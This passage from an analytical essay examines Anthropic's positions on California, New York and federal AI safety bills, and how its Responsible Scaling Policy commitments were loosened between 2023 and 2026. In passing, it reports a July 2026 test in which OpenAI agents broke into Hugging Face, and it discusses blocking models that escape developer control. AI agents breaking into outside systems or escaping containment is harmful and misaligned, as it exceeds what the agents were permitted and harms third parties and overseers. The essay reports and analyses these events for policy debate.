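Tegmark also accused Anthropic of "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". He said it had proposed amendments on matters under every legislative committee so that each committee would have another chance to kill the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson did not address the procedural accusation, but said that the bill's current version could blunt America's competitive edge and that the company wanted to refocus it on frontier safety and on approaches that could adapt to the technology.

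The charge is about intent, which the documents cannot prove or disprove. Most of the letter's requests are deletions, which a lawmaker could have accepted without meaning to reopen the whole bill. The feared delay did not happen. The bill passed the Assembly's judiciary committee on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Wiener amended it in the appropriations committee on 15 August, and the full Assembly passed it on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Tegmark may have been right that the amendments carried this risk, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic wanted the bill to fail that way.

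According to the 2025 critique, Anthropic's leaders at first told staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that they should support only federal legislation. After employees pushed back, the critique said, the company softened its opposition and sent the July letter. This account relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has confirmed it publicly. One commenter who disputed the critique's wider case called the claim that Anthropic had watered down the bill "complicated", because the company had proposed moving from a strong bill with no chance to a weaker one that might succeed. He rejected as false the claims that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and that only internal pressure made it behave better than its rivals.

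Some of the public record is consistent with the alleged starting point. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a later California bill, it still wrote that the federal government was better placed to handle frontier safety than a patchwork of states. This shows that Anthropic preferred federal law, but not that its employees revolted. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that such risks might in theory belong at the federal level, but that he feared Congress would not act in time. Anthropic could have reached that view by arguing with its staff or by watching Congress.

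The LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* noted that Anthropic had recently joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. Companies join such groups for many reasons and often disagree with them on particular bills. But Anthropic said it shared the bill's aims while paying for membership in a group that lobbied against the bill, which made its own position less clear.

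### The August letter and the missing word "support"

In the letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that the bill had improved enough that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. He thought the rules would be a manageable burden for companies like his and would largely spare smaller ones. He valued the requirement to have an SSP and be honest about it, because some developers still had no such plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. He also liked that the bill tied a company's liability to the quality of its plan.

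The subject line of the July letter ended with "Support if amended", while the August subject line was only "SB 1047 (Wiener)". Critics pointed out that letters supporting a bill in Sacramento customarily say so in the subject line, so the governor's staff would not have filed the August letter as support. This criticism holds, because Anthropic had followed the custom a month earlier and so evidently knew how to state a position, and Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill anywhere in the August letter.

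The omission did not break a promise, because Anthropic had committed to supporting the bill only if all its amendments were adopted, and they were not. But it made the letter weaker than many of the company's admirers believed. Critics suspected the ambiguity was useful because the company could tell safety researchers it had backed the bill and tell Amazon it had not. Nobody has produced evidence of such a conversation. Amodei expressed uncertainty, which, if real, would also have led to a letter like this one.

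Amodei argued that the best answer to a fast-moving field was "very adaptable" regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the bill closely, replied that SB 1047 was about as flexible as he could imagine a law being. The final text mostly supports Mowshowitz. Developers wrote their own plans and could change them, and his *Guide to SB 1047* explained that the state's safety guidance was not mandatory. The main exception was the binding rules for auditors. Amodei's worry about them was reasonable but speculative, because nobody had written them yet.

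He expected the potential for serious misuse to emerge in as little as one to three years, and thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three. If both estimates were right, serious danger could arrive before the kind of regulation Anthropic would accept. Anthropic proposed relying on incentives in the meantime, and in August it judged that the amended bill provided them.

Amodei also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, writing that until very late they had paid too little attention to avoiding unnecessary burdens. Some evidence supports him. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the amended version very reasonable. But most of the organised opposition continued. On the day Wiener announced the amendments, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Russell Wald of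 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for academics and open-source developers.

### Rivals, employees and the veto

Other large developers were less favourable, and OpenAI opposed the bill. In the same week as Amodei's letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Before the amendments, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried that the bill would harm innovation, especially in open-source AI. He called the bill hard to fix.

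Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, disagreed with most of the industry. Two days before the Assembly vote, he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Like Amodei, he hedged his support, but Amodei had not recommended passing it. The two statements made it harder for opponents to argue that no serious AI company could accept the bill.

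The Assembly passed SB 1047 with 48 votes in favour (FastDemocracy). *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) still described it as controversial. Asked about the bill, Anthropic declined to comment beyond pointing to its August letter, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Anthropic had a month before Newsom's decision to go beyond the letter's "likely" and endorse the bill, but it did not.

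In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, signed a letter in a personal capacity urging Newsom to approve SB 1047. The signatures from Anthropic show that some people there wanted a clearer position than the company had taken, but they are not evidence that staff had pushed the company towards the July letter, as the 2025 critique alleges.

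Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Foley & Lardner, his concern was which models it covered. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of where a system was used. Anthropic had not raised this objection. It had asked for power to narrow the coverage further over time, and in August Amodei accepted that the bill should focus on models that needed substantial resources.

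There is little reason to think that the unresolved points in Anthropic's letter were decisive in Newsom's veto. He was already facing opposition from OpenAI, Meta and members of his own party in Congress, so a clear endorsement from Anthropic would probably not have changed his mind, though no one can know. Critics also claim that Anthropic's early opposition discouraged friendly organisations from spending money on the bill, but they offer no names or figures, so the effect is impossible to judge.

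After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener used the group's work for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed outright the year after the veto.

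## Anthropic's positions on AI bills after SB 1047

Anthropic's record in the two years after SB 1047 suggests that its resistance to parts of the bill belonged to a pattern, though a less hostile one than its critics describe. The company supported laws that make developers publish safety plans and follow them, and it opposed an attempt to stop states from passing such laws. It was much more reluctant to let officials judge a developer's safety or halt a model before anyone was hurt. It made some concessions on this in late 2026, after safety advocates attacked a federal bill that Anthropic had written.

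### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that resembled SB 1047. Large developers would have to write safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

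Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, wrote on X that the company had no official position on the bill. But he complained that it was too broad and that the state might impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which would put smaller companies at risk. Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the bill, answered that it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. He also said that courts normally reserve the largest fines for severe violations.

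Bores was right about who was covered. RAISE counted what a developer had itself spent on training, so it did not have the flaw that Anthropic had found in SB 1047's rules on modified models. Most people who hear "smaller companies" in such a debate think of startups, though one could argue that a company with a $100 million training budget is small beside Google and that a $10 million fine would hurt it. Bores said lobbyists were already using the claim about smaller companies against the bill.

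The November 2025 critique of Anthropic called Clark's claim plainly false, and he is not known to have corrected it. Anthropic never formally opposed the RAISE Act, but its best-known contribution while Governor Kathy Hochul was considering the bill was a misleading argument against it. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and Anthropic welcomed the result.

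### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In the same months, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans had put into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. White House officials, already annoyed that the company had hired several former Biden staffers, had come to see it as an obstacle. Most technology chief executives were trying to win the administration's favour.

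Anthropic declined to comment on that report, but Dario Amodei made his opposition public on 5 June in an essay for the New York Times. He argued that AI was changing too quickly for a ten-year freeze, and that without a federal plan the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a national transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and deal with the dangers they find. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies but that no federal law required them to.

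Amodei also wrote that a federal transparency standard could then replace state laws. He objected to banning state laws with nothing in their place. His condition for letting Washington override the states, disclosure rules, was fairly modest compared with what Anthropic later asked for.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, so Anthropic's lobbying probably did not decide the outcome. The lobbying is still good evidence that the company's support for regulation was sincere, because the ban would have spared Anthropic from future state AI laws, and opposing it angered an administration that could do the company a lot of damage.

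### What SB 53 requires and why Anthropic backed it

After the veto of SB 1047, Scott Wiener tried again with SB 53. The bill's main duties, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED and The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describe them, are these:

- Large developers must publish their safety policies and disclose their risk analyses.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.
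- They must share internal risk assessments with the state in confidence.
- They must not retaliate against whistleblowers.

SB 53 is much weaker than the final SB 1047. It has no general duty of reasonable care, creates no new liability if a model contributes to a catastrophe, and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Under SB 1047 a judge could have ordered a careless company to stop before anyone was harmed, whereas SB 53 relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers also cut the bill's requirement for outside audits in early September, just before Anthropic announced its support.

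The bill closely matches half of what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. It sets the 15-day reporting limit Anthropic requested, and the state can act mainly when a developer fails to publish or follow its plan, or lies about it. But the bill leaves out the other half, liability after a catastrophe, so a developer with a thin plan faces less legal risk than it would have under Anthropic's proposal.

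Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so. It repeated that it preferred federal rules but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that, without a legal requirement, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The argument is reasonable, and in making it Anthropic in effect admitted that voluntary commitments like its own might not survive competition.

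Amodei told KQED he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because complying with precise tests would have been too rigid. That objection fits the bill's early drafts better than its final text, which let developers choose their own tests. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, also preferred SB 53. He praised its "measure of legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

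Amodei said Anthropic already did what SB 53 would require, so by his account the bill would demand little new of the company. But business and technology groups were fighting the bill, and Wiener called Anthropic's support courageous. Newsom signed it at the end of the month. In October 2026 Amodei claimed that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". He did not say which provisions it had wanted, so outsiders cannot check this.

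Anthropic continued to support state bills of this type. In 2026, it and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project backed one in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Until October 2025, most of the criticism had come from people who thought Anthropic wanted too little regulation. That month David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of wanting too much. Responding to an essay in which Clark had written about his fear of AI, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted to shape the law to its own advantage. He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

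Amodei replied with a public statement a week later. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because startups were among its most important customers. He repeated that the company would rather have one national standard than many state ones, and listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the administration.

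Amodei had the stronger argument. Capture usually works by imposing costs that large companies can afford and small rivals cannot, and SB 53 puts its main duties only on large companies. A month before Sacks's attack, Amodei had told KQED that he liked the bill's distinction between large and small developers because "We don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". A narrower version of the charge is more plausible, since a law that requires what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic less than it costs a big competitor with weaker practices. But a company that believes its own safety practices are necessary would also want the law to require them, so this advantage does not show that the fear was insincere.

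### The federal bill that Anthropic wrote

By 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than transparency. In June it published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed independent safety tests and a government power to block or deter the release of models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would apply to developers that used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

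On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, and the company confirmed that the draft was its own. It would have required frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would assess the companies and their models. Companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

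The main dispute was over the power to stop a model. Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the case met this test. It would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not work, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). If the judge agreed, the court could halt the model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

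The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure of AI risks, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic was therefore proposing to replace the core of SB 53, which it had endorsed a year earlier, and of the RAISE Act, which it had welcomed. States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, as well as ordinary liability through the courts. But the draft appeared to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe.

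### What the critics objected to

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. That bill would also override some state laws, but in return it would license the evaluators and let the Commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. He added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. He thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research.

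Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to sell labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This problem is familiar wherever companies choose and pay their own inspectors. The draft's ban on tying payment to results would not solve it, because a company could hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model running. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does because state courts would lose their general power to stop dangerous conduct. At about this time, eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to use that power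 to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

Bores argued that, under Anthropic's own June condition, the draft should not have overridden any state law, because it was weaker than the framework and in some places weaker than existing state laws. This is the most damaging criticism, and Anthropic came close to conceding it when Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law.

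Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of weak rules for everyone. The company had reason to be afraid. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", allowed that a safety-minded company might limit emergency powers if it did not trust the president to use them responsibly.

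That defence explains the requirement to convince a judge, but not the restrictions on states. States had not abused any such power against Anthropic, and they might have checked a president who ignored a real danger. The restrictions were probably deliberate. Earlier in 2026 Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state governments, had said that the power to block a model should belong to the federal government, though he described the question as still evolving.

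Sacks, by contrast, objected that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The threshold was one-tenth of SB 1047's, but the $500 million revenue test would have excluded nearly every company that people normally call a startup.

### Anthropic's answers

Cimino replied publicly on 18 October, two days after the leak. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had always wanted any override of state law to be narrow. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called that part of the draft "not precise enough". He promised to rewrite it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating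 a company's ability to shut its models down.

Cimino said courts should be able to use the blocking power quickly in an emergency, but that it needed protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft left the government's export controls and national security powers in place. That weakens the theory that Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself, because Washington had used export controls against the company in June.

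Cimino said the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz thought events had already shown that they were too high. In July 2026, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He wrote that such an attack would not have triggered anything under the draft. He overstated this, because a model could be blocked for the danger it posed, whether or not it had already done damage, and Cimino said the draft required companies to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. But a judge might well have found that the Hugging Face attack did not threaten harm on that scale, so Mowshowitz's worry about blocking is justified.

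Amodei joined the argument later in October, in a longer exchange with Calvin about Anthropic's overall conduct. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. He also pointed out that in June he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases, when few others in the industry would, and that opponents had attacked Anthropic intensely for it.

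On 30 November he published an essay with five principles for legislation, covering only companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, lists them:

- Developers would have to assess risks before release and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
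- Independent evaluators would get access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above a given capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block those that did not.

Amodei now wanted federal law to set a minimum in most areas, with states free to go further, and wanted companies to remain liable for negligence even if they had followed the rules. This was a large change from the September draft. He had predicted something close to it in his 2024 letter on SB 1047, writing that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years.

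Trahan had announced on 19 November, before Amodei changed his position, that the FRONTIER Act would also let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats, who mostly opposed overriding the states, had also just won both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that the outlook for AI legislation would probably change when they took control in January. Amodei may have been persuaded by the critics or may have been responding to the likely votes in Congress. Either way, the backlash shows that Anthropic's first offer to Congress was weaker than what it would accept. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals had been received coolly outside the company.

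| Bill | What Anthropic asked for | Its final position |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | No formal requests, but Clark criticised its breadth and its fines | Neutral when it passed, then welcomed the amended law |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No ban, and a national transparency standard instead | Opposed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Legal transparency duties for large developers, and a stronger text than the final one, according to Amodei | Endorsed |
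| Massachusetts AI safety bill, 2026 | No publicly known changes | Supported |
| Anthropic's own federal draft, 2026 | Independent evaluators, blocking only with a judge's approval, and federal rules in place of state ones on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Promised to revise it, and Amodei later called for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed |

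## Commitments removed from the Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it warned that competition could push labs to cut back their safety programmes. By then it had already weakened parts of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before training a model at the current level, and another to keep its finances ready for a pause in training. In February 2026 it gave up its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

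Critics often call these removals broken promises, but a company breaks a rule only if it fails to follow it while the rule is in force. Anthropic has done this with the RSP, although the breaches it has admitted were small. It has also changed rules before breaking them, sometimes announcing the change and giving reasons, so that people could object or adjust their trust. When it changed the text without announcing it, people may have gone on relying on a promise that no longer existed.

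In version 1.0, Anthropic said its board would approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the company would note any update in the document before acting on it. The table below follows five subjects from that version through versions 2.0 (2024), 2.1 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Subject | 1.0, September 2023 | 2.0, October 2024 | 2.1, March 2025 | 3.0, February 2026 |
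|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the next level | ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | ASL-4 thresholds, and a check against them before releasing an ASL-3 model | A fresh look at all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | No further ASL tiers |
| Preparing for a pause | Plans and finances that can support one | Internal expectations, procedures and exercises | Unchanged | No commitment to pause |
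| Missing safeguards | Pause training | Equivalent interim measures, or else withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights, and no training of equally capable models without the required security | Unchanged | A public Risk Report that explains the decision to continue |
| Competitors' behaviour | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency | Possibly looser rules if a rival passes a threshold without similar safeguards | Unchanged | Stronger safeguards only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
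| Routine checks | Tests at least every three months | Full tests after six months of improvements | Unchanged | A Risk Report every three to six months |

### What version 1.0 promised

In 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, which it expected to need next. It thought it was too early to define ASL-4, because nobody had built systems that dangerous. To keep the rules ahead of the models, it wrote, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". It would do the same for ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on.

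Without this promise, Anthropic could have reached ASL-3 with no written rule for when it would next have to stop. Defining a test in advance also makes it harder for a company to choose a standard that its newest model happens to meet.

To test for ASL-3 autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic would treat passing half the tasks as a warning sign of ASL-3.

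The company would run its tests every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold margin, so a model that had just triggered a warning would still be some way from real danger.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to its weights and decide whether to delete them.

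It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". A pause would be expensive, because a laboratory must keep paying for staff and computing power while competitors release better products. The clause addressed the risk that a company relying on each new model to pay its bills might be unable to stop, whatever its policy. During a pause, Anthropic would have kept its existing models available to customers while it worked on the missing safeguards.

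The policy said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that other language models posing a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for its own to do so, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom."

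### The breaches Anthropic reported and its case for flexibility

When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy. It found four instances in which it had fallen short of the letter of the rules:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which the text arguably required.
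- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

These are the clearest cases of Anthropic breaking its own rules. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, and there is no independent assessment to compare with its judgment. Weak testing is a more serious lapse than a three-day delay because it can fail to reveal a dangerous ability. But Anthropic chose to report the weak testing, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering.

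The company concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better and make its rules more flexible. In version 2.0 it relaxed three of the four rules it had failed to meet. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, stopped requiring the board to approve tests in advance, and dropped the fixed safety margin. The company said that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods, that fixed tests might miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate a safety margin with confidence.

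These problems are believable for the first company to try such a policy, but the solution made Anthropic's decisions harder to check. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to pause training if a model passed half the autonomy tasks and the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready. If it then decided the test was too strict, it had to write a new one and update the public policy before resuming. Under version 2.0, staff write a report arguing that a model is far enough from each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the argument succeeds. Outsiders have little way to judge the argument themselves.

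The new method was stricter in one way, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this rule, without having established that the model needed them.

Anthropic also disclosed a significant change to its autonomy rule. Passing the autonomy tests would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards, only further testing and faster preparation, because the company had decided that abilities at that level did not require those safeguards. Anthropic stated the old rule, the new one and its reasons in the changelog at the end of the policy.

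### What Anthropic left out of the 2024 changelog

Anthropic introduced version 2.0 in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "a more flexible and nuanced approach", and said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it replaced the promise about finances with promises to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses", write procedures for pausing, and run exercises. These steps are useful, but they don't ensure that the company could afford to pause.

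Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had made "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments and gave examples, but it did not mention removing the finance clause there or in its notes on the policy's web page. That page links to redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for version 2.2 and every version since 3.1. It has none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, in which Anthropic made the changes that critics object to most. Readers had to compare the two policies by hand to discover that the finance clause was gone.

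This revision was quiet and arguably a breach of Anthropic's own policy. In version 1.0, which was still in force when Anthropic adopted version 2.0, the company said it would note "any updates". Anthropic could argue that publishing the new text was notice enough. But in version 2.0 it also promised to record "any differences from the prior draft in a change log", and the changelog in that version did not record them all.

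The changelog left out good news too, so the omission was not necessarily an attempt to hide bad news. Version 2.0 added a pledge not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, and to let anyone who signed one reveal it. The pledge put in writing much of what Sam McCandlish had promised after the secret agreements came to light, but the changelog did not name it. More likely, Anthropic listed only the changes it found most notable. If so, it did not consider its ability to afford a pause especially notable, which is itself a reason for concern.

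The clause was always hard to check because Anthropic was a private company and outsiders could not examine its accounts. They cannot tell whether it ever set money aside or arranged its contracts with a pause in mind. When the clause was removed, they lost a stated obligation that they could have asked Anthropic about.

Two other changes went unmentioned. Anthropic now owed only capability thresholds for ASL-4, not tests. The deadline also moved later, since version 1.0 required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, while version 2.0 required a check against the new thresholds before releasing one. Training comes months before release, and under version 1.0 a model counted as dangerous once it existed, because someone might steal it.

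The other unmentioned change was a new footnote about competitors. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add only a little to the total danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. This reversed the reasoning of 2023, when Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. From October 2024, the pause commitment depended on how competitors behaved.

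### The end of the ASL-4 promise and Garrison Lovely's article

Anthropic first acknowledged dropping the ASL-4 promise in the changelog for version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It wrote that it had decided not to maintain its commitment to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level, because doing so "would add unnecessary complexity". It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally come in groups that match the levels, and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

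The point about groups is sound, because a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could do much AI research, so no single test can show that a model has reached ASL-4. But this explains only why Anthropic no longer wanted to define a whole level at once. It could still have promised to define the test for the next threshold in each field before training a model that had passed the current one. The new commitment requires the company to reconsider its thresholds, but not to settle on tests before it needs them.

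The changelog was also five months late, because Anthropic had already removed the original wording in October 2024. On the policy's web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor, clarifying updates and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but was now releasing a model under ASL-3 safeguards without a public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked.

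Lovely updated the article after Anthropic told him that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He answered that the 2023 promise had been more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy did not include. He also clarified that the version history on the website did not explicitly flag the removal, but a redline linked there discussed it. A reader commented that he should also say that Anthropic had replaced the promise with a new one and had recorded this at the end of version 2.1.

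Anthropic was right that it had specified thresholds. In March it had added CBRN-4, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross this threshold if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs come close to the work of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 safeguards. It had also split its AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

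Despite its name, AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security rather than ASL-4 safeguards, along with a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Only CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were thresholds for ASL-4, and Anthropic said it would describe the ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 in a future update.

Lovely was therefore right that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 promise. The company must have had some tests for the higher thresholds, because it said it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards. But it had not published the tests in advance, so outsiders could not know whether it had set the standard before seeing the results.

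His headline is half right. "Quietly" is unfair to version 2.1, because Anthropic disclosed the removal in the changelog and gave a reason, although few people read to the last page of a policy when Anthropic calls the update minor. The word better describes October 2024, when the promise actually changed.

That earlier change, which Anthropic did not disclose, may have kept it from breaking the promise. The 2023 policy set the deadline at the point in training when a model set off the ASL-3 warning signs. A model released in late May 2025 was very probably in training before the end of March, so it may have reached that point before Anthropic published any ASL-4 threshold, though outsiders do not know when the warning signs appeared. But version 2.0 had already replaced the training deadline with a release deadline the previous October, and Anthropic met the new deadline.

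Lovely had asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying it had a defined process that involved the board and the trust. That process determined who inside the company had to agree to a change, but it did not guarantee that the public would hear about it. Lovely thought Anthropic should clearly flag any change significant enough to need the trust's approval. However, Anthropic only had to consult the trust, not get its approval, and it had to do so for every change. A better test would be whether a change removes or weakens a promise.

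### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

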